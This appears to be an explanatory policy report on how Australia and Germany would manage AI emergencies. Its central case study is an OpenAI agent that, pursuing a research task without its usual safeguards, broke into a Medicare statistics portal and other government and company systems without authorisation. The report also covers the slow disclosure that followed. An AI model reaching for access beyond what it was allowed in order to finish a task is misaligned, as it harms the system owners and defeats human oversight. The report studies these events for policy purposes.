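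The framework covers crises that are "natural, human-induced or technology-caused", so AI events are within its general scope. It excludes crises that governments manage mainly through policy, such as financial and economic ones. If an AI discovery caused a run on banks but broke no systems, the Treasury and the central bank would probably handle it outside the framework.

### NEMA and the National Coordination Mechanism

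NEMA is the Commonwealth's disaster agency. It was set up in 2022 to replace Emergency Management Australia, which had long done this work, and a newer disaster recovery agency. It leads on floods, fires and cyclones. For most other hazards it supports the lead agency, mainly by running the National Coordination Mechanism.

The mechanism is a series of meetings that a senior NEMA official chairs or co-chairs. Participants can include Commonwealth agencies, states and territories, companies and charities. Joe Buffone, a senior NEMA official, placed it at the centre of the framework. According to *Criticality of Emergency Communications* (Buffone, 2024), its purposes include building a shared picture of events and defining the problem quickly. Officials began using it regularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and PM&C later wrote it into the framework.

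Suppose an AI model used in hospitals began to fail in four states. NEMA could bring together the four health departments, the supplier, the telecommunications companies and the Commonwealth's cyber officials the same afternoon. The supplier might learn how many wards relied on the model, and the hospitals when to expect a repair.

But the chair cannot order a state to disconnect its hospitals or make a company hand over its logs. If an AI developer in San Francisco declined the invitation, the Commonwealth would need a power under another law, such as the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. The mechanism works best when everyone wants the problem solved and mainly lacks information, as in a fuel shortage or a storm, but a developer facing lawsuits might be less willing to share what it knows.

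The Commonwealth, states and territories have a separate agreement on how to cooperate during a national cyber incident, the Cyber Incident Management Arrangements (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2022). Its aims include stopping an incident from spreading or becoming a national crisis, and giving the public consistent information. State cyber officials can therefore join the response before anyone convenes the wider mechanism.

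### What the Auditor-General found in 2024

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) concluded in 2024 that PM&C had developed a "largely appropriate" framework. It welcomed the September 2024 revision, which clarified roles and strengthened oversight. Its findings on the preceding years were less reassuring.

Nobody had made a structured assessment of whether the crisis systems were ready before a review that began in March 2023. The updates between 2020 and 2023 mostly recorded changes in the names and duties of departments, and PM&C did not engage the states and territories on three of them. As of July 2024, 32 per cent of the publicly available national plans had not been updated for more than three years. That is a long time for a plan that may have to deal with AI, since one last revised in mid-2021 would predate ChatGPT.

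Staffing and practice were also weak points. The Australian Public Service has a surge reserve that sends extra officials to a crisis, but they are generalists, and the 2023 review had found a shortage of people qualified for crisis management roles. An AI emergency would need even scarcer skills. NEMA's two national exercises each year concentrated on natural disasters, and from 2022 they included knock-on effects such as mass power cuts. This is useful preparation for the disruption an AI failure could cause, but it would give officials little practice in working out what a model had done. NEMA agreed to a recommendation that exercises cover other hazards as well as natural disasters.

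The ANAO did not examine how officials performed in real crises, so its report is better evidence about preparation than about results. Many of its criticisms also concern the arrangements that the 2024 revision replaced. The audit was published the same year, too early to show whether the revision has made the Commonwealth better prepared.

### Where an AI event would land

PM&C calls its approach all-hazards, but it chooses who leads a crisis largely by the cause, as a hazard-based plan does. The same AI model could therefore produce crises with quite different leaders. The table applies the framework's hazard list to five imagined events.

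| Event | Likely hazard | Lead Minister | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to lock hospital records | Cyber incident | Cyber Security | Department of Home Affairs |
| An AI agent breaks into a government database | Cyber incident | Cyber Security | Department of Home Affairs |
| Faulty AI software cuts power to a large city | Energy supply crisis | Energy | Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water |
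| Somebody uses a model to help make and spread a virus | Public health crisis, or terrorism if the motive is political, religious or ideological | Health, or Home Affairs | Health department, or Department of Home Affairs |
| A hospital model recommends wrong doses while every network runs normally | Unclear | Emergency Management, until ministers agree otherwise | NEMA, until officials agree otherwise |

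An AI event would most obviously fall under the cyber entry. The National Cyber Security Coordinator in the Department of Home Affairs would usually be the lead official, working from the department's *Australian Cyber Response Plan (AUSCYBERPLAN)*. PM&C defines a cyber incident broadly, as an "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it covers an AI agent that breaks in on its own, and probably also a bad update that makes a system unavailable.

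An AI model can do serious harm without meeting this definition. In February 2026, an article in The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that AI incidents do not clearly match any hazard on the list. This is clearly true of the virus in the table, since the model and its network could both be working perfectly. The case of the wrong doses is more debatable. An official could call it a cyber incident because bad recommendations damage the integrity of hospital information, but a health department might well disagree.

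When no hazard on the list fits, PM&C works with NEMA and other agencies to choose a coordinating agency, based on where the effects mainly fall. NEMA leads until they agree. The list also has an entry for a "novel or ambiguous hazard", with the same default. Read strictly, that entry probably excludes AI incidents, because it covers only hazards that nobody anticipated and that no existing plan can handle, and the Commonwealth has anticipated AI incidents. This should not matter much, because the general rule also gives NEMA the lead on any hazard without a designated leader.

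The default lets Australia start responding quickly under an all-hazards plan, led by NEMA, which already knows the state emergency services. But NEMA would depend on other agencies for AI expertise.

The lead agency can also change during a crisis. If Home Affairs was leading the response to an apparent cyberattack and the main problem turned out to be harm to patients, the Commonwealth health department could take over while Home Affairs continued the cyber work. The two agencies could agree to the change, or PM&C could make it after consulting them. State health departments would then have a new Commonwealth counterpart, but their own responsibilities would stay the same.

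### What the National AI Plan promised

The Commonwealth's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, left the question unresolved. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said existing arrangements would continue to guide the response to major AI incidents. The government would also "consider how AI related harms are managed" under the framework, so that roles and responsibilities remained clear. It set no deadline and did not commit to adding AI to the hazard list.

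The chapter named Home Affairs as the policy lead on AI and national security. It also announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, monitor risks and share its findings with ministers and regulators. In a crisis, the institute could supply some of the expertise that NEMA lacks. Neither role determines who would coordinate the response to an AI emergency that was not a cyber incident.

In August 2026 the framework in force was still PM&C's September 2025 version, which predates the AI plan. No later version with an entry for AI appears to have followed. PM&C gained an Office of AI in July 2026, but the office's task is to develop national AI standards and attract AI training to Australia. On 24 September the department announced a rapid review prompted by the Medicare portal breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* include roles and escalation in AI incidents, and the findings are to inform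 a review of crisis management arrangements.

It seems that a bad experience can speed up additions to the list of specified hazards. Cyber incidents were added in September 2023, after a review of earlier crises showed that responsibilities were unclear. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government now also plans a dedicated AI regulator. A regulator could give Canberra more power over AI companies, but PM&C would still have to decide who leads when a faulty model harms patients in several states.

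## What happened when an AI agent breached an Australian government portal?

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally got into a Medicare data portal without authorisation. OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell the agency that runs the portal, and the officials who would normally coordinate Australia's response heard nine days after that. The agent did little direct damage. The case is mainly evidence about how quickly a warning gets from a company to a government and then spreads within that government, and it bears only indirectly on the states.

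### From the breach to the announcement

The most detailed timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. It uses Australian time, so it dates the breach to 19 June, while some other accounts give the US date, 18 June.

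The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a Commonwealth agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. and retrieved public and non-public data. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

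In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. In early September Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

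OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The company described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Staff found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during their daily check of the inbox. On Monday they began testing whether the weakness was real, while work to secure the portal was under way. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day.

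The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach around 19 September. Bot Mutiny recounts that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

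### Whose delay was it?

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Six stages make up that total.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, or Services Australia by detecting the intrusion |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
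| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to the Prime Minister's office and the coordinator | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia or the Australian Signals Directorate |
| Prime Minister's office to the public | About 19 to 24 September | About 5 days | The Prime Minister's office |

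OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, and the 29 days are the hardest part to excuse. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response.

The choice of inbox is easier to defend, since Services Australia had set it up for reports of security weaknesses. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, and it used the same channel as an outsider who had found a bug. Its chief executive could meet the acting prime minister, so the company could also have telephoned an official.

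Canberra's nine days would be very long in an emergency, though OpenAI took 83. Checking the tip before raising an alarm was reasonable, because agencies receive plenty of false tips, but the checking was slow to start. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, yet staff looked at the inbox once a day, and formal testing didn't start until after the weekend. It is also hard to see why the agency took twelve days to contact a company that had offered a briefing in its first message.

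Auditors had given some warning of this. In a 2024 audit of cyber incident management, separate from its audit of the crisis framework, the national audit office found that Services Australia had an incident response plan but no timeline for escalating its response, according to GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it, but it is unclear whether it had carried them out by September 2026. It did tell the Australian Signals Directorate about the weakness on the day it confirmed it, so some of the later delay may have arisen elsewhere in the federal government.

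### Which of the five tasks failed?

The clearest failure was in detection. Services Australia apparently did not detect the intrusion before the email arrived. OpenAI found it only because a different incident, the Hugging Face attack, had prompted the company to search its old records.

The breach was plainly a cyber incident, which the National Cyber Security Coordinator would usually lead on, but the coordinator heard nothing about it for nine days, and leadership of the response suffered. The lack of an AI entry in the crisis management framework doesn't explain the delay, and nobody needed an emergency declaration.

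Only OpenAI could act on the AI system. The agent was internal to the company, so an Australian minister had no publicly available service to restrict, and its run had presumably ended long before August. Services Australia could secure its own portal, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agent had been trying to do.

The breach had few practical effects to manage. The public learned of it late and in instalments. Part of the delay was justified, because announcing a weakness before fixing it invites others to exploit it, but the instalments are harder to excuse. OpenAI continued to send notices after the Prime Minister's announcement, and by 10 October it had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

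### Were the effects minor?

In September Albanese expressed "extreme concern" (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). On 10 November he called the direct implications "minor", but said the matter was serious and that a similar incident elsewhere could do more harm. The statements are compatible, since officials had only begun to investigate when he made the first.

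The available evidence supports the milder description. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept any access. Albanese told reporters that there had been no "broader compromises" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This is plausible because the portal exists to publish statistics. But much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agent broke in, and the government hasn't published its own findings, so outsiders can't compare the two.

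"Minor" also describes only the outcome, which depended largely on which system the agent happened to enter. The delays did not, so the first warning might have taken just as long to arrive if an agent had copied patient records instead. A more destructive agent would probably have been discovered sooner, because hospital staff notice when their screens go blank. The breach is therefore a better guide to harm that goes unnoticed at first than to a sudden breakdown.

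In November, Deputy Prime Minister Marles said the review had found that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That is a little hard to reconcile with the government's order in September that departments urgently review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

### What the states were told

At least one state was also breached. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the New South Wales government said the incident had also affected its Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. On 1 October OpenAI told the state's Premier's Department about another intrusion, in June, into a National Parks and Wildlife Service application that holds historical fire data. The state disclosed this the next day and said its investigators had found no unauthorised access to personal information, according to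 Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

New South Wales learned of the parks intrusion from OpenAI, at least three months after it happened and three weeks after the company emailed Services Australia. The state's 24-hour reporting rule does not help when an agency has not detected an intrusion.

It is unclear how the state learned about the crime statistics bureau, or whether Canberra warned any state or territory before the Prime Minister spoke. Commonwealth officials knew from 15 September that an OpenAI model had found a way into a government website, and state officials could have used this information to check their own websites. Secrecy had a purpose while Services Australia was fixing the portal, but confidentially warning the eight state and territory cyber offices would have carried fairly little risk.

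Beyond this, the case is weak evidence, in either direction, about how well the two levels of government would manage a shared emergency. The same company's agents broke into both governments' systems, but the break-ins were separate. New South Wales worked on its intrusion with its own cyber agency, much as the Commonwealth did with Medicare. No state had to keep hospitals running without software or compete with another state for specialists, and no premier had to decide whether to declare an emergency.

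### The rapid review

The government ordered a review by its own officials and released the terms of reference on the day the breach became public. PM&C led the work with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI also took part. They had five subjects:

- what companies and agencies must report, when and to whom;
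- how Commonwealth bodies share information, divide responsibilities and escalate an incident;
- what AI companies must tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
- whether existing laws, penalties and enforcement deter such incidents;
- how to protect government networks against AI.

These terms cover the failures in the timeline well, but they don't mention any state or territory. They also concern "Australian Government" arrangements for a cyber incident, so a hospital model that recommended wrong doses could fall outside them.

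Several of the reviewers were examining their own conduct. Services Australia had left the email unread for a day and a half, and PM&C maintains the crisis framework. Insiders can work quickly and see classified material, and this group finished in less than seven weeks. But the government has withheld the full report, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how critically the officials assessed themselves.

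PM&C published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. These protections would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that companies share about cyber incidents.

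Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, and a new offence for a developer whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company's conduct would have broken the proposed laws.

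Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something is a modest commitment. Protecting companies that report also conflicts somewhat with prosecuting companies that fail to prevent harm, because a developer's lawyers may advise it not to report if the report could become evidence. The limited use model could reduce this conflict, depending on how ministers draft it.

It is unclear whether any of the 18 recommendations gives the states a role. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Information Age mentions one, but their accounts quote only a few of the recommendations. The Commonwealth has consulted more widely before. After criminals attacked MediSecure, an electronic prescriptions company, in 2024, the National Office of Cyber Security consulted state and territory governments extensively for its evaluation, according to Home Affairs' *MediSecure Evaluation Report*.

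### The planned regulator and reporting duty

On 10 November, ministers went further than the recommendations quoted in press reports and announced an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies, including for failing to notify the government rapidly of an incident or refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. The government plans to put the mandatory protections in a bill in 2027, so for now OpenAI and its competitors have no such AI-specific duties in Australia.

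The government had proposed a reporting duty before the breach became public. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described the duty as part of the proposed national AI standards on 18 September, about a day before the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach. The breach probably made the proposal easier to pass and the penalties heavier.

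A duty of this kind would have fixed only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 24 hours of learning about it, Services Australia would have heard by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. To shorten those eight weeks, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely, or Services Australia its portal. One of the obligations under consideration, to maintain security controls at every stage of development, might help with OpenAI's part of that delay. The nine-day delay inside the government would need a different remedy, such as an inbox that is monitored overnight and a rule about whom to call.

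The proposed duty is to notify "the Australian government", which in Australian usage means the federal government. If an agent entered a state's hospital records, the federal regulator might therefore learn of it before the state health department. Unless the 2027 law requires the regulator to pass on such reports, the state would depend on the company to notify it separately, as New South Wales did with its parks application.

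## Where does Germany's line between disaster protection and civil defence leave an AI emergency?

In Germany, the sixteen Länder are the first to handle a peacetime AI emergency, however large it is, because they are responsible for disaster protection (Katastrophenschutz). The Federation is responsible for civil defence (Zivilschutz), which covers only the effects of war. It can send help, and if a disaster endangers several Länder it can order them to lend one another police, but it cannot take command of their hospitals or crisis staffs. The federal government wants new legislation by 2027 but said in July 2026 that it was not considering a constitutional amendment, so this division will probably last.

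### War or peace

Articles 30 and 70 of the Basic Law leave public tasks and lawmaking to the Länder by default, and no other article gives the Federation general power over disaster protection. Article 73 gives the Federation exclusive power to legislate on defence, including the protection of civilians. Hermes (2022), in *Zum Ausbau der Kompetenzen des Bundesamtes für Bevölkerungsschutz und Katastrophenhilfe*, explained that this power covers only dangers directly connected with armed conflict, because the constitution mentions the protection of civilians as part of defence.

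The Federation prepares for war in peacetime by training staff and buying equipment, but its strongest powers depend on a formal decision. A state of tension, the stage before war, normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. A state of defence requires an armed attack on Germany or the imminent threat of one. It normally also needs a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Land governments. During a state of defence, the federal government may give instructions to the Land governments.

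Responsibility therefore depends on the cause of the harm, not its size. If a faulty update shut down the software in every German hospital in peacetime, each of the sixteen Länder would be responsible for managing its own disaster. If a missile hit one hospital during a war, protecting the patients would be a matter of civil defence.

The same fire brigades and aid organisations work in both disaster protection and civil defence, so local crews would notice less of a difference than the legal division suggests. In civil defence, the Länder act on the Federation's behalf. The main changes are in who may instruct the Länder and who pays.

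The Federation also has peacetime powers over particular subjects. It used its power over infectious diseases to impose the "pandemic brake" in 2021. The EU AI Act and German infrastructure laws also give some authorities powers over companies. None of these powers puts a federal official in charge of a Land's disaster response.

### Who declares a disaster

Each Land has its own disaster law. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) compared these laws and found that the main responsibility lies with the lowest disaster authority, normally a rural district or a larger city. Whoever leads the operation can generally give orders to individuals and use property if the disaster requires it.

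As it stood in 2022, Baden-Württemberg's law defined a disaster as an event that endangers vital supplies or many people's lives or health to an unusual degree. The danger must be serious enough that one authority needs to direct the whole response. Like Ontario's, this definition does not depend on the cause, so a district leader could immediately apply it to failed hospital software. The district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld declared a disaster after a cyberattack in 2021.

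When an event spreads across several districts, a higher Land authority can usually take over. Bavaria declared a disaster for its whole territory in March 2020 because of COVID-19. But nobody in Germany has a general power to declare a national disaster in peacetime. In a nationwide AI failure, some Länder might declare a disaster while others affected by the same fault did not. The federal government would also have no formal declaration, like the one an Australian Prime Minister could use, to show how serious the situation was.

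### How the Federation can help

Article 35 of the Basic Law provides the main ways for the two levels to help each other.

| Route | Condition | Who starts it | What the Federation may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assistance, Article 35(1) | One authority needs another's help | The authority that needs help | Lend experts, equipment and soldiers, who gain no police powers |
| Help in a regional disaster, Article 35(2) | A natural disaster or an especially grave accident | The Land | Send soldiers, the Federal Police and other federal staff |
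| Action in a disaster across Länder, Article 35(3) | The disaster or accident endangers more than one Land | The federal government | Order Länder to lend police to others, and send soldiers and the Federal Police to support the police |

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste wrote in 2007 that the federal government provides help at a Land's request in a regional disaster and by federal directive in a disaster that spans several Länder.

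Mutual assistance would probably be the most useful route in an AI emergency, because it does not require a disaster. A Land ministry could ask the BSI, the federal information security office, for analysts, and the Federal Agency for Technical Relief (THW) for generators.

The directive power is narrow. *Article 35 (3), first sentence of the Basic Law*, a guide from the German armed forces, describes it as a power to instruct the Länder "on the deployment of supporting forces", and the constitution mentions only police forces. More police would help if traffic signals failed or fake official messages caused a panic, but the federal government could not use this power to make a Land disconnect its hospitals from an AI model or share its software specialists.

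The Bundesrat can also demand an end to the federal measures at any time, and the government must end them once the danger has passed. Hermes concluded that even under Article 35 the disaster remains the Länder's responsibility, and that the Federation gains no power to coordinate their work.

### Would an AI event be an "especially grave accident"?

Because an AI failure is not a natural disaster, it would have to count as an "especially grave accident" before a Land could request disaster help from the armed forces or the federal government could issue a directive. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) explained this term in disputes over the Aviation Security Act, a 2005 law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft.

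The judges struck down that power in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen § 14 Abs. 3 des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes (LuftSiG)* (2006), but they accepted a fairly broad meaning of "accident". Their examples included a serious train crash, a nuclear accident and a power cut that affects vital services. They also accepted that the term covers deliberate harm and events that are almost certain to lead to a catastrophe.

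Misuse, loss of control and failure could therefore all qualify. Government lawyers in Berlin would not need to decide whether an attack by an AI agent counts as an accident or as sabotage, a question that might be difficult for their Canadian counterparts.

The harm must still be severe. In a joint decision of its two panels, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) limited the term to exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. Overstretched police in a Land do not meet that threshold. The accident must also have begun, and catastrophic damage must have occurred or be imminent.

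The Bundeswehr's *Article 35 (2), second sentence of the Basic Law* describes such accidents as "catastrophic damage events that have already started", ranging from a severe chemical accident to an extensive terrorist attack. Given the ruling, that is correct if it means that the chain of events has started, but most of the damage may still lie ahead.

If an AI agent had disconnected several electrical substations and was disconnecting the rest, the situation would probably meet the test before the power failed. A warning that a criminal group planned to use a model against the grid would not meet it. A model that recommended wrong doses in many hospitals is harder to classify, because a few deaths in each might not look like a catastrophe until someone added them up. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would fall far short of the test.

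Deploying the armed forces in a disaster across several Länder could also take time, because the federal cabinet has to make that decision together, even in urgent cases. In *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that let the defence minister decide alone in such cases.

This matters less for AI than for hijacked aircraft. Soldiers can guard a substation or carry patients downstairs, but few could repair a model. The BSI's analysts can help through ordinary mutual assistance, which does not require a catastrophe.

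### When nobody knows who is attacking

Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down power stations in four Länder. Control room operators might struggle to tell whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or an uncontrolled AI agent was responsible. Unless there is enough evidence of an armed attack to justify a state of defence, the Länder have to treat the event as a peacetime danger.

Finding the attacker may take a long time. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste's *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026) describes how attackers can hide behind other people's hijacked computers. Even if investigators find the machine that launched the attack, they may not know who was using it or for whom.

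Even if a foreign state were proven responsible, the attack would not necessarily count as an armed attack. The legal scholar Barczak, quoted by the research service, says a cyberattack reaches that level in international law only if it causes considerable harm to people and property and destroys critical infrastructure. Barczak thinks this is conceivable only in exceptional cases. A hostile state could therefore do a great deal of damage while the Länder remained in charge of the response.

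The Bundestag could declare a state of tension, which the Basic Law does not define precisely. But two-thirds of those voting would have to agree, perhaps while the attacker was still unknown.

If an AI agent had escaped everyone's control, there would be no enemy state, so even very heavy damage would probably remain a matter for disaster protection and the police. Article 91 gives the federal government a stronger power against threats to the existence of the Federation or a Land, or to the free democratic order. The government can take command of a Land's police if that Land is unwilling or unable to fight the threat itself. But this power, too, covers police and not hospitals or software.

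### Who may strike back at the attacker's computers?

Active cyber defence means going beyond protecting one's own networks, for example by breaking into the attacker's computers to stop an attack. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a cybersecurity bill in the Bundestag. The research service then examined which federal bodies could take active cyber defence measures under the constitution, but did not assess the bill itself.

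In Germany, averting danger is in principle a task for the Länder, mostly for their police, so defence against civilian cyberattacks probably is too. The Federation may act only where the Basic Law gives it power over a particular field. This division closely resembles the one in disaster law.

| Federal body | Where it might act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) | International terrorism, if the danger crosses Land borders, no Land police force is clearly responsible, or a Land asks | This power does not cover ordinary cybercrime |
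| Federal Police | Attacks on border, rail or air traffic systems | It must not become a general police force |
| Domestic and foreign intelligence services | Finding out who is attacking | Current law confines them to gathering and analysing information |
| BSI | Protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure | Active countermeasures probably go too far |
| Armed forces | Military cyber operations, mainly against other states | The rules for military deployments apply, and the Bundestag may have to consent |

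Some have suggested that the nature of cyberattacks gives the Federation an unwritten power over them. Most reject this, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. Such powers exist only for subjects whose structure requires a single national rule, and the critics do not think active cyber defence is one of them.

The critics seem to have the better legal argument, since Land police forces could hold these powers. It is less clear that they should, because sixteen forces would have to compete for the same few specialists, and two of them might interfere with the same server without knowing about each other.

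The Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, an association of criminal investigators, wants a clear constitutional basis for federal cyber defence. It points out that a 2006 constitutional amendment gave the BKA its power over international terrorism. That amendment would have been unnecessary if the Federation's older power to cooperate with the Länder on policing had been enough.

The BKA's terrorism power would probably not cover an AI agent that was only pursuing its task, because terrorism involves spreading fear through violence or threats to put pressure on somebody. Such an agent would probably fall to the Land police, or to the Federal Police if it had entered the railway's systems.

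### What the federal centres may do

The Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK) opened in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and severe floods on the Elbe in 2002. It trains crisis managers, advises people on protecting themselves, and gives the Länder special vehicles for firefighting, medical care and chemical or radioactive hazards. It works mainly on civil defence, but the Länder can use much of this equipment in ordinary disasters.

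The BBK also runs the national warning system, which sends alerts to phones, broadcasters and public display boards. The Länder and municipalities use it every day, so a district could warn residents through this federal system in an AI emergency.

Two joint bodies connect the BBK with the Länder. The joint situation centre (GMLZ) gathers reports around the clock and helps find scarce equipment. The joint competence centre (GeKoB) brings federal and Land officials together to share information and improve their planning. It gives advice "without shifting" the legal division of responsibilities, according to *Zeitenwende in der Zivilen Verteidigung* (2026), the federal government's written answers to questions from the Greens.

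GeKoB's officials are also developing a shared digital picture of current emergencies. It was still in trials on 9 July 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's answers to questions from the AfD in *Umsetzung, Finanzierung und Bundeszuständigkeit des Pakts für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026).

Officials at these centres could notice the same small fault in several Länder, but only if somebody sent them the reports. According to Hermes, the Federation regularly lacks the information it needs in events that affect several Länder, and existing law relies on voluntary cooperation. A hospital might also report the fault to its software supplier and the health ministry without any of them thinking to tell the disaster authorities.

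The Federation may coordinate relief measures if the affected Länder ask, but the Länder keep control of the operation. The Federation cannot go much further because the Basic Law largely forbids mixed administration. According to Hermes's summary of the Constitutional Court's case law, the Federation and the Länder must each carry out their own tasks with their own staff, money and organisation. Even if a Land agrees, federal officials cannot share in decisions about its tasks unless the Basic Law allows it. Sharing information, giving advice and coordinating plans are lawful as long as they do not shift power in practice.

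The Court enforced the ban in 2007, when it ruled against job centres that the federal employment agency and local authorities ran together, partly because it was unclear who was responsible for what. Parliament amended the Basic Law in 2010 so that the job centres could continue.

A joint crisis staff for an AI emergency could therefore meet, compare logs and agree on a plan, but its federal officials could not order a Land's hospitals to stop using a model, even if all sixteen interior ministers had promised to obey.

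### Should the BBK become a central office?

For several years, reformers have wanted to turn the BBK into a central office (Zentralstelle), a constitutional category of federal body that coordinates the work of the Federation and the Länder, as the BKA does in criminal policing. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to do this while respecting the federal division of powers.

The liberal FDP, one of the three coalition parties, commissioned Hermes's opinion. Hermes, a law professor in Frankfurt, concluded that Germany would need a constitutional amendment to create a coordinating office that does not depend on voluntary cooperation. This conclusion suited the FDP, which wanted reform, but the Bundestag's research service had reached the same one.

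Hermes also drafted the amendment. It would add civil protection, meaning civil defence and disaster protection together, to two lists in the Basic Law: the fields in which the Federation may regulate its cooperation with the Länder (Article 73) and the permitted central offices (Article 87). A federal law could then require the Länder to provide information and support, and the BBK could make decisions that bind them.

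It is disputed whether a central office may give instructions to Land authorities. Hermes thinks it may, although he took the opposite view in a 2018 legal commentary.

An amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing one.

Some Länder and associations defend the present split, among them the Deutscher Landkreistag, which represents the rural districts. Their practical argument is strong because local leaders know their area and work with its volunteers all year. The federal interior ministry also accepts that the Länder and municipalities have the crews on the ground. A central office might add a layer of approval without adding many rescuers.

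In an AI emergency, the case for compulsory reporting is much stronger than the case for federal command, because officials need a national view to spot a common fault but not to move a hospital's patients. Hermes's text could permit both, so the Länder have some reason to be wary of it. A narrower amendment could require the Länder to share information but let them decide how to respond.

Neither version would let Germany compel a developer in California to hand over its logs, because the proposed powers concern cooperation between German authorities.

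### The 2026 pact and its promised law

The present government has chosen to fund civil protection within the existing constitution. On 20 May 2026 the federal cabinet adopted the plan in the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Eckpunkte Pakt für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026), promising 10 billion euros for civil protection by 2029. About 6.4 billion is for the BBK and the THW, 3.3 billion for the emergency services' digital radio network and 0.5 billion for the federal mapping agency.

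The federal government said in its answers to the AfD that the announced 10 billion euros were already in the 2026 budget and the existing financial plan, so the announcement did not create a new fund. The next day, it told the Greens that the funds were "additional". Both descriptions can be true, since spending is rising compared with earlier years. For example, the main budget figures for the BBK and the THW grow from about 790 million euros in 2025 to 1.3 billion in 2026.

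A former BBK president has estimated that about 30 billion euros is needed. The federal government replied that it would first use current funding to improve protection, and that the Bundestag could then consider more.

Much of the pact covers equipment for war and physical disasters, including more than 1,000 vehicles and tens of thousands of protective suits. It does not mention AI, but parts of it would help in an AI emergency. Backup generators, for example, are useful whatever caused a power cut. The interior ministry also wants better channels for exchanging classified information with the Länder. If those had existed in December 2026, federal officials could have used them to send Land governments details of the weaknesses in cryptography, had they chosen to share them. In June the BBK published practice scenarios for municipalities, including cyberattacks on local administrations.

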